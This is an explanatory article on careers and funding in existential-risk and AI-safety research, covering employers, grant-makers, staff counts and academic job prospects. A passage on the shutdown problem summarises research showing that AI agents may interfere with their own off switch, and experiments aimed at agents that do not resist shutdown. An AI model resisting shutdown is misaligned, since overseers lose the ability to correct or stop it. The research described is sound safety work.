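# Careers in existential-risk research: university posts and independent institutes

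## Who employs people to study existential risk?

Researchers in universities and independent non-profit institutes built up the study of existential and global catastrophic risks from the early 2000s. AI companies and governments now hire for it too, because much of the field works on the long-term risk from artificial intelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. For example, a nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt over two centuries. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove might be existential even if humanity survived.

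Organisations in the field use "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" loosely. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg's (2024) history of the Oxford institute where he worked, counts both premature extinction and the loss of long-term potential as existential risks. The University of Cambridge's page for donors, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, includes only threats to the existence of the whole species. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, uses "global catastrophic risk" to mean a risk of major permanent harm, which its director, Baum (2015), noted is close to what others call existential risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) applies the same term to climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions and near-Earth asteroids. Job advertisements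 could therefore describe much the same work or quite different work, whichever term they use.

### What the work consists of

A philosopher in this field spends most of the week reading, writing and discussing drafts, with some time for seminars and referees' reports. The publication list of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for philosophy, economics and psychology that ran from 2018 to 2025, shows the kind of papers this work produces. One is Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Thornley asks whether anyone could design an AI agent that pursues its goals competently without preventing or causing the pressing of its own off switch. He proves theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the switch, even when they lose something by doing so. A philosopher might spend a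 week on such a paper stating one condition precisely, or discovering that a proof needs a stronger one.

A machine-learning researcher may start from the same question but spend the week building a training environment, running experiments in it, reading the results and fixing bugs. Thornley and four co-authors did this kind of work for *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, training simple agents to move around small grid worlds. Their reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour in training, gave lower rewards for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs at random while still collecting rewards efficiently. The researchers reasoned that an agent with no preference about how long it runs has less reason to resist shutdown. The agents in the experiment were much simpler than commercial AI models, and repeating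 the test on a commercial model takes far more computing power and often the company's permission.

Policy researchers write for officials and the public as well as other scholars. According to *Think tank research*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, junior analysts collect data, read papers and government documents, and draft parts of reports. Senior staff choose the questions, settle the conclusions and present them to journalists and ministers. The profile gives a working week of 40 to 60 hours, but it is an older piece based on written sources and interviews with only three think-tank employees. Between January and August 2026, for example, Baum published a paper in the journal *Futures*, a report with four colleagues on how militaries affect catastrophic risk, a symposium on world peace, and nine shorter articles on subjects from political corruption to AI and cybersecurity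 (Baum, 2026). Researchers also do work besides writing. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) includes a survey of 168 scientists on the origin of COVID-19 and conversations with 23 people who wanted advice on entering the field.

### Six kinds of employer

These three researchers could do similar work under quite different contracts. The table shows the usual terms for each kind of employer, though individual contracts vary.

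| Employer | Who signs the contract | Who can end it | Where the money comes from | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University department | The university | The university, and only for narrow reasons once the researcher has tenure | Student fees, public funds, endowment, research grants | Journal referees; hiring and tenure committees |
| University institute | The university | The university; many contracts lapse when a grant runs out | Grants and gifts that the university receives and holds | Journal referees, the institute's director, funders |
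| Independent institute | The institute, or a charity that sponsors it | The institute's management, under its board | Foundations, private donors, some contract work | Management, funders, the people who use the research |
| AI company | The company | The company | Investors and customers | Managers; outside reviewers where the company permits publication |
| Government institute | A ministry or agency | The ministry or agency, under public-service rules | Taxes | Senior officials and ministers |
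| Grant with no employer | Nobody: the researcher signs a grant agreement | The funder, usually by declining to renew | A foundation or grant-making fund | The funder's staff and advisers |

University departments and university institutes are easy to confuse because the same university employs the staff of both. A department teaches students and is expected to last for decades. An institute is a research centre that is legally and administratively part of the university but depends mostly on continued fundraising. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, is one such institute. Its *Privacy Policy* names the Regents of the University of California, the university's governing body, as legally responsible for personal data.

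Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also depended on the university to hire and keep staff. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg recalls that this constrained some of its choices of researcher. In late 2023, the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts.

A university's name does not guarantee funding. The founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced it in 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, according to the *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

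An independent institute is a non-profit research organisation outside any university, company or government. A think tank does research mainly to inform policy. The two categories only partly overlap. Harvard's Belfer Center, for instance, is a think tank inside a university. Independent institutes make their own hiring decisions and answer to a board, but the harshest judge of their work may well be a funder. When the foundation Open Philanthropy explained a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, it said that the judgments on the page were mainly those of three named staff members. A philosopher's paper is also judged by a handful of readers, but a rejected author can submit it to another journal, while an institute that loses a large funder has fewer alternatives.

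AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI develop the most capable AI models and also employ safety researchers. The best-known government institute is the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. People move between all these kinds of employer. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent institute, lists former members in government, at all three of those companies and in other think tanks. Tony Barrett, who co-founded GCRI, left its core team in late 2024 for a post in the US Department of Homeland Security.

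Researchers with a grant and no employer are typically early in their careers or between jobs. A fund pays them to spend some months on a stated project. They choose their own hours and often their own question, and they arrange their own tax, insurance and pension. Nobody can sack them, but they have no guaranteed income after the grant ends.

### The academic ladder

An academic career starts with a doctorate, a supervised research degree that takes three or four years in Britain and often five or six in the United States. The next step is a postdoc, a fixed-term research job that usually lasts one to three years. Many people hold two or three in different cities. In North America, the tenure track follows. A university appoints an assistant professor for a trial period of around six years, after which a committee reviews the person's publications and teaching and asks outside experts for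 letters. Those who pass get tenure, an appointment with no end date that the university can terminate only for narrow reasons, and the rest normally have to leave. Britain ended tenure in this strict sense for new appointments in the late 1980s, and its universities offer permanent contracts after probation. Posts are scarce at every step after the doctorate, and 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk* describes academia as intensely competitive.

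Some posts at university institutes are outside this career ladder. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page on the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), lists research associates, senior research associates and one assistant professor, in global risk and health security. The assistant professorship is on the ladder, but research associates, however senior, usually have fixed-term contracts and can spend ten years in such posts without getting any closer to a permanent one.

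Even a director's post can depend on a grant. A grant notice from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit (*University of Cambridge*), records $1 million for CSER and says that the institute's support let the centre fund a five-year position for its next director, Matthew Connelly, from July 2023. By 2026 the director was S. M. Amadae, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae*.

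Some institutes have also created their own programmes for people early in their careers. FHI opened a two-year Research Scholars Programme in 2018, along with scholarships for Oxford doctoral students whose subjects ranged from law to zoology. The Global Priorities Institute ran a programme for economists who had not yet begun a doctorate, and the programme's alumni went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

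### How non-profit money works

An independent institute has no students and usually little to sell, so its researchers' security depends on the kind of grants it holds. An institute may spend an unrestricted grant on any of its work, whereas a project grant pays for one stated piece of work. FHI had both, at different times. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008, and staff had to produce the promised "deliverables" while protecting some time for the questions they cared about more. Sandberg says that in those years they might have to do research "just to pay the bills". Later, unrestricted money from Open Philanthropy let the institute expand in the directions its researchers preferred.

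Overhead is the percentage that a host institution adds to a grant to pay for its buildings and administration. If a project costs $100,000 in salaries and travel and the university charges 50 per cent, the funder pays $150,000. Large American universities have negotiated rates above 50 per cent on federal grants, but private foundations often refuse to pay nearly that much. Independent institutes also need offices and accountants, but they budget for these themselves and can choose cheaper ones.

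Runway is the number of months an organisation can keep operating on the money it has. In the *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates*, GCRI asked donors for $1.5 million to cover its three leaders for three years, plus a modest sum to spend at its discretion. That comes to about $42,000 a month. An organisation spending at that rate, with $250,000 in the bank and no income, would have a runway of six months. Even staff with permanent contracts would be wise to ask about their employer's runway.

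Small institutes often have no legal identity of their own. Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives a project's donations, so that donors get their tax deduction, and usually runs its payroll and accounts for a fee. GCRI's older website, for example, lists it as a project of a charity called Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. People who join such a project may have the sponsor's name on their employment contract, and the sponsor's rules apply to them.

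### The main organisations, 2000 to 2026

- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and now works mainly on warning the public and on technical proposals for AI governance.
- 2005: Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford. It closed on 16 April 2024.
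- 2011: Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI, which remains active under Baum and has moved to a new GCRI website.
- 2012: The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up CSER. It is now one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.
- 2016: Berkeley opened its centre, as CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) records. CHAI's website is still up in 2026, though the latest progress report in its menu ends in May 2023.
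- 2018: GovAI started inside FHI, as the successor to smaller groups at Oxford and Yale. It left the university in 2021 and continues as an independent non-profit.
- 2018: The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford. It closed at the end of July 2025.
- 2021: Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, both non-profits for technical AI safety research, began work in Berkeley.
- 2023: METR, which measures what AI models can do without human help, split off from the Alignment Research Center as a separate non-profit. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, started in London under the fiscal sponsorship of another charity.

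## How many people work in these organisations, and who pays for them?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025. The total is made up of roughly 600 full-time equivalents (FTE) in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTE. He counted only AI work, which leaves out people who study pandemics, nuclear war or catastrophic risk in general, and GCRI does not appear in his tables.

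### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed every organisation he could find, with its founding year and headcount. He based each headcount on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published research, and calls the result an intuitive guess. His revised technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff, or about nine each. His non-technical list has 45 organisations with 489 FTE staff, or about 11 each.

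Few organisations are close to those averages. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on AI models, has 50 non-technical FTE and GovAI has 40, while 19 of the 45 organisations have five or fewer. On the technical side, the UK's AI Security Institute has 50, Anthropic 40 and METR 31, while more than half of the organisations have five or fewer. Some entries are one person. But organisations with 15 or more FTE account for 57 per cent of the staff on both lists.

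Sorting McAleese's rows by employer gives a rough idea of where the jobs were in 2025.

| Employer | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE |
|---|---|---|
| University centres and research groups | 131 | 53 |
| Large AI companies | 90 | 20 |
| Government bodies | 51 | 85 |
| Independent institutes, start-ups and others | 332 | 331 |
| Total | 604 | 489 |

On these figures, universities had about one job in six. The largest university entry is Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with 25 full-time-equivalent staff, followed by the Stanford Center for AI Safety and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with 20 each. CSER has three full-time-equivalent staff.

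### What the count misses

Universities' true share is probably higher, because McAleese looked for organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. This method misses a machine learning professor in an ordinary department who spends half the week on the subject. A researcher at CHAI told him that the centre had about 18 technical FTE, not the 10 in the table, and that many academics work on safety without using the label. The table also overcounts in places. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTE worked on the risks of advanced AI, while the rest studied ethics and other subjects.

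The company figures also look low. Readers of the post were surprised that it listed only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and one said DeepMind's team had more than 40. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His count therefore excludes engineers who do safety work for only part of the week. His non-technical table covers OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic.

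McAleese's growth curve has a more basic problem. He gave each organisation its present headcount in every year since its founding, so the curve includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. It shows about 50 technical FTE for 2015, but a reader who was in the field at the time remembered 30 at most. The curve changes only when an organisation opens or closes, so the 21 per cent annual growth rate he fitted to it leaves out all hiring by existing organisations.

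Comparing the 2022 and 2025 estimates avoids that problem but creates another, because the 2025 list is more complete. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up with each revision, and suggested the 2025 total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese thought his change of model explained part of the rise. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites a much looser 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand people", which includes researchers at AI companies and in academia.

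Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026, but the figure of 1,100 is likely to be well out of date, because individual employers have reported fast growth. The research institute FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within the year, and BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, grew from 6 staff to 20 in six months.

### Who gives the money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists the main foundations and funds. Manifund runs a website where people post funding proposals for donors to read, and it makes some grants itself. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates, and those for 2026 are mostly targets or projections.

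| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Staff (FTE) | Size of grants | Route and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 | $12,000 to $160 million | Mostly finds its own grantees; decides open calls within 3 months |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 | Not published | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 | Not published | Occasional calls; otherwise finds its own grantees |
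| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 | $100,000 to $15 million | Mostly finds its own grantees |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | 100 | 12 | Not published | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | 10 | About $550,000 on average in 2026 | Rounds; about 5 months in 2026, with faster grants between rounds |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 | Not published | Open; aims for one round a month |
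| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About 15 | 40 | 1 | Not published | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 | Up to $1 million in its latest call | Calls for proposals, mainly from academics |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost 0 | 11 | 1 | $100 to $200,000 | Open; 5 to 12 days on average for its two main programmes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | About 10 | 2 | Not published | Open; first reply within 21 days |
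| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 | Up to $500,000 | Open; sometimes a few days |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2, under its old name | 4 | 1 | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Open; 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder pays another. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for 72 per cent of the 2025 total and 54 per cent of the 2026 total. The fall in its share depends on other funders giving as much as they hoped. Longview has since taken down the page with its $200 million target, and the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of AI safety grants by 1 November.

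Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2026 Moskovitz also became the second donor to SFF, after Jaan Tallinn. He provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round that year. An institute with grants from both Coefficient and SFF may therefore be relying on the same household for both.

Coefficient Giving's spending has risen quickly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with the 2026 total on course to pass $1 billion. In August 2026 alone the foundation committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its biosecurity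 grants also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The foundation has also cut steps from its grant process, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator.

Dividing $1.85 billion by 1,100 people gives about $1.7 million each, far more than anyone in a think tank earns, and many of those people work for companies or governments that these funders do not pay. The figure is so high partly because funders announce several years of support at once. Laboratories that run experiments on large models can also spend heavily on computing power, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for more. Some of the money goes to training courses, events and organisations that have barely started hiring.

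### Two mid-sized institutes

Epoch AI, an independent institute that collects data on AI progress, publishes the larger donations it receives, with dates and amounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient between June 2022 and October 2026, totalling $47.8 million. The other donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, from donors including SFF, Tallinn and several individuals. Coefficient has therefore given about 96 per cent of the combined amount.

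This money is unrestricted except for $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing and $70,000 to improve a mathematics benchmark. The latest grant, of $22.7 million, is almost exactly a third of the $68 million over three years that Coefficient announced for Epoch in September 2026, so it is probably the first annual payment. Epoch had received about $25 million in the four years before that announcement, and it now plans to roughly triple its capacity.

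Epoch also sells its work. Its clients include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the EU AI Office, the British government and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as a commercial consultancy, so that donors do not subsidise its clients, and it puts any profit into its public research. It also seeks editorial control over anything it will publish from a contract. Contract income could reduce the harm if a large grant ended, but Epoch does not publish what its clients paid, so outsiders cannot tell by how much.

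FAR.AI presents its finances as more varied. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, CSET and the AI Safety Fund, which an association of AI companies set up. It does not say how much each gave. A copy of Coefficient's grant records on Longterm Wiki (2026) lists one grant to FAR.AI in September 2025, of $28,675,000 over three years. If the $30 million includes that grant, as the dates suggest, the other four supporters together provided only a small part of it. The AI Safety Fund now appears to be winding down, according to Manifund.

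The Coefficient grant comes to about $9.6 million a year over three years. FAR.AI planned to use its new funding to double its research team, open a technical governance division, train more than 20 fellows a year and run more workshops. An applicant to either institute could reasonably expect the money to last two or three years, after which much depends on one funding renewal.

### Money for universities

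University researchers can apply for some grants that are closed to most independent institutes, but these grants are smaller. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, concentrates on academic research. In 2025 it gave about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects, an average of about $370,000 each. In 2026 it joined Google DeepMind and others in offering grants for research on safety when many AI agents interact, with up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones, over one or two years.

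In the United States, AI Forge, a programme of the federal research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university-led work on interpretability, control and robustness. Awards in its second cycle are about $1.5 million for one year. If an award has to cover overhead at 50 per cent of research costs, about $1 million is left for the research. In Britain, the AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million from public, philanthropic and company sources. Nvidia has also promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

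Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research alone, and McAleese put Redwood's staff at 10 full-time equivalents in 2025. No university programme in Manifund's list comes close to that amount for a single group. University money can also be slow to arrive. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls in May 2026 with decisions due that summer, but had announced no winners by November. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowships while it reassesses the programme.

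The comparison is a little unfair to universities, because lists of grants leave out the salaries that universities pay. A university normally pays its tenured professors whether or not a foundation supports their work, and they need grants for doctoral students, postdocs and computers. At an independent institute, grants may have to cover the director's salary as well.

### Wealth from AI companies

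Much larger sums may come from people who own shares in AI companies, above all Anthropic. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. By 24 November they had fallen below the offer price, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

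Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price. Each $10 fall in the share price would reduce that value by about $13.5 billion. Dagens PS notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them.

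About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme under which the company matches the shares they donate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that matching could add $53 billion. The remaining $80 billion of the $156 billion is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5 per cent of the company's shares.

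That fund is a poor guide to what research institutes will receive. It is part of the company, and its first commitment was $200 million to study the effects of AI on workers. Anthropic has also suggested that it might pay particular groups of people directly. Staff can donate to any charity, including those for global health or animal welfare, but TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of their giving would go to AI safety and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good.

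Very little of this money could have reached anyone by the end of November. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, which runs to mid-May 2027, and the founders up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Even after a donation is made, the money may not reach researchers soon. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives them a tax deduction immediately and lets them recommend recipients later, possibly after several years. The payments that Anthropic and its founders had made public by the end of November were for other purposes, such as the company's $50 million for the city of San Francisco.

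The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has begun to pay out money, but little of it can be identified as funding for AI safety. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. Across all its programmes, including medicine, it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements by late September and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures from *Inside Philanthropy* that Manifund cites. Its target of $1 billion in a year counts approvals, not payments. OpenAI's staff can also donate shares, which the company began allowing again in November 2025 after a delay of about 18 months, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).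 There is no public total for these donations.

An institute would be rash to hire people on the basis of these pledges, but it might sensibly prepare to grow. Coefficient says it is rushing partly because organisations need time to recruit and plan before they can use a larger budget well.

### Money, grantmakers or experienced staff?

Grantmakers find projects for a foundation to fund, check them and recommend an amount. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads some of Coefficient's AI grantmaking, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that there were far too few of them. He expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient often hired fewer people than planned, and had just extended an application deadline because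 too few people had applied.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, did not see how this could be true. He could name five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. SFF brings in part-time grantmakers for a month or two, and they give away millions based on common-sense judgements that a group is good and needs money. Alexander argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that SFF should stop if it does harm.

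Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from funders other than Coefficient, which is scarcer. It may have worthwhile uses for extra money that fall below Coefficient's standard. It may also have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for someone to have time to assess it. He added that much of his team's work is identifying a needed organisation that doesn't exist and recruiting a founder for it, which takes far longer than judging an application.

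Of the problems listed in that reply, only the delays come from a shortage of grantmakers. An organisation that wants a second large donor lacks money from another source, and even a fully staffed foundation would turn down one that falls below its standard. Alexander's objection therefore holds for some established groups, but Muehlhauser has the better case for new organisations, and the growth in Coefficient's grants supports him. His colleague Julian Hazell has pointed out that Coefficient's technical safety team tripled in size in about a year while its grants went from $40 million to more than $140 million, with no obvious drop in quality by the team's own judgement.

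In September 2026, Coefficient still named staff time as the main limit on its work, despite simpler approvals and much larger grants. Yet Manifund noted that Coefficient's careers page had no open roles in mid-October. This may be because Muehlhauser, by his own account, hires some generalists straight from university, but only as many as his experienced colleagues can manage. A commenter observed that the recent graduates he gave as examples had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

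The shortage of grantmakers is thus partly a shortage of experienced people, which also affects the organisations that receive the grants. Coefficient reports having more promising projects than people to work on them. It is looking for founders among the staff of AI companies and encouraging its grantees to raise salaries to compete for researchers. In September it opened Project Tailwind, a call for new AI safety organisations with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The scale of the call suggests that Coefficient does not have plenty of strong teams waiting for money.

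Junior applicants may still find it hard to get a job. Alexander complained that organisations plead for people, receive thousands of applications and then reject nearly everyone, because they wanted several years of experience all along. Small projects can also fail for lack of money. When a new scheme called grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but it had enough money for only 33. At the end of 2026, the field's greatest shortage is probably of experienced researchers, managers and founders, but individuals and small groups without a track record are still short of money.

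## What does a university post give a researcher, and what does it ask in return?

A tenured professor has more freedom to choose what to study than almost anyone else in the field. Getting tenure usually takes more than ten years, and most people with a doctorate never hold a permanent academic post.

| Stage | Usual length | Freedom over topic | Who judges | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
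| Doctorate | 3 to 4 years in Britain, often 5 or 6 in the US | Depends on the supervisor and the funding | Supervisor, then examiners | A thesis with original results |
| Postdoc | 1 to 3 years, often more than once | Wide on a personal fellowship, narrow on someone else's project | Supervisor; committees hiring for the next job | Publications and references |
| Tenure track | About 6 years in North America | Wide, if the work wins grants and gets published | Senior colleagues and outside experts | Publications, grants, teaching |
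| Tenure | Until retirement or resignation | Very wide | Referees and grant panels, but the job no longer depends on them | No fixed standard |

### Who judges the work at each stage

Doctoral students depend heavily on their supervisors. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on the risk of human extinction from AI, tried to let his seven doctoral students at Cambridge drive their own research, according to the introduction to the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. A student whose stipend comes from a supervisor's project grant usually has less choice. Krueger found his own doctorate tough partly because the people around him didn't really understand or care about the risk from AI, and he has suggested that applicants coordinate so that several end up in the same place. Examiners judge whether the thesis makes an original contribution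 to its discipline, which it can do without reducing any risk.

Postdocs need to publish quickly, because they will be applying for their next job within a year or two. In a comment on LaCroix's (2026) *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson said he has happily hired people who had no publications and had not finished their doctorates. But if someone has spent two or three years as a postdoc and still has no publications, he sees "a pretty big red flag". A postdoc whose main idea will take four years to work out would therefore be wise to also pursue one that takes a year.

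LaCroix co-directs Academic Philosophy Data Analysis (APDA), a project that surveys philosophy graduates and tracks their careers. The typical respondent had published one article or chapter by graduation. By their first permanent job, they had published four and taught five different courses. Publications seemed to help more than teaching. Graduates who got permanent posts had a median of two publications when they finished, compared with one for those in temporary posts, but had taught slightly fewer courses. LaCroix suspects that wealthier departments both give their students less teaching and place them better. A professor at a research university said their department looks for one or two publications as proof that a candidate can publish, and after that cares only about the quality of the ideas.

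Assistant professors choose their own questions, within limits. The computer scientist Austin Henley recalled having "supreme freedom" on the tenure track, as long as he met expectations for funding, publications, service and teaching. He resigned after three and a half years, although his mid-term review had gone well and he liked his colleagues (*Leaving academia*, 2022). Zhong (2025), a newer assistant professor, spends up to half an hour every Monday recording anything that might count towards the university's annual progress report.

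Professors seem to use the freedom tenure gives them. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Tenure and research trajectories*, followed more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines, whose publication rates rose sharply before tenure and peaked just before the decision. Afterwards, output stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology but fell substantially in subjects such as mathematics and sociology. Tenured researchers also tried more novel work, and fewer of their papers became highly cited. That may suit a field with so many unanswered questions, but a philosopher who waits for tenure before taking a risk may wait until 40.

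### The odds of a permanent post

In computer science, few people go straight from a doctorate to the tenure track. *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, reports the plans of 1,553 people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024. Of these, 54.9 per cent had a definite job that was not a postdoc. Of that group, 28.0 per cent were going to work in academia, and 60.7 per cent of those academic jobs were on the tenure track. Multiplying the three shares shows that about 9 per cent of all the recipients, or some 145 people, had a definite tenure-track job.

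Another 21.6 per cent had arranged a postdoc, and some of them will reach the tenure track later. If a third did, the total share reaching the tenure track would rise to about one in six. The survey covers only the first job, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which collects its data from departments, shows a similar pattern. Among new computing PhDs from American universities whose jobs were known to their departments, 61.7 per cent went to industry and 32.2 per cent to academia, which combines tenure-track and other jobs. Departments did not know what had happened to more than a quarter of their graduates. The federal survey is more complete. Its response rates are above 90 per cent, while Taulbee's average 73 per cent, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

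Philosophers are more likely to get permanent academic jobs. In *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords*, Jennings traced 6,314 people who earned philosophy doctorates between 2014 and 2024, mostly from English-language programmes. She found 40 per cent in permanent academic posts, 34 per cent in temporary ones and 17 per cent outside academia, with no employment record for the other 10 per cent. Among the most recent graduates, 34 per cent had permanent posts, compared with 30 per cent of the equivalent group in 2022. Her data are less complete for 2024 graduates, but they give no sign that the market has got worse.

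The figures of 40 per cent and 9 per cent do not show that philosophy is the easier career. Jennings counted permanent jobs found up to ten years after graduating, while the computer science figure covers only graduates' first step. Many computer scientists also never apply for a university post, because companies offer them attractive jobs. A philosopher who fails to get a university post has fewer alternatives that use the same training.

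The choice of doctoral programme matters a great deal. The University of Southern California placed 39 of its 54 philosophy graduates in permanent academic posts, or 72 per cent, while the University of Arkansas placed 17 per cent. Jennings also found, according to Daily Nous' *Placement & AOS*, that recent graduates in ethics, political philosophy and the history of philosophy did better than those in logic, science, language or metaphysics. This pattern favours someone who studies obligations to future generations over a decision theorist.

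Policy researchers often come from political science. In the American Political Science Association's survey *Students on the Job Market*, a little over a third of candidates in 2024–25 took tenure-track jobs and nearly half took academic jobs off the tenure track. The survey covered only 181 candidates from 31 institutions.

### Krueger's case for academia

Krueger explained in a 2021 blog post, *AI x-risk reduction*, why he had recently accepted a tenure-track position at Cambridge. He compared universities with AI companies, where many people who worried about existential risk thought they would have more influence.

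Krueger's main argument was that a professor can train more new researchers. He estimated that a professor could produce about ten in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. Those researchers could then train others, so the difference would compound. He called this a quick estimate, and it doesn't account for how many of the ten would have entered the field anyway. He later discovered that Cambridge would not let him supervise more than eight doctoral students at once, though he said there were ways around the rule.

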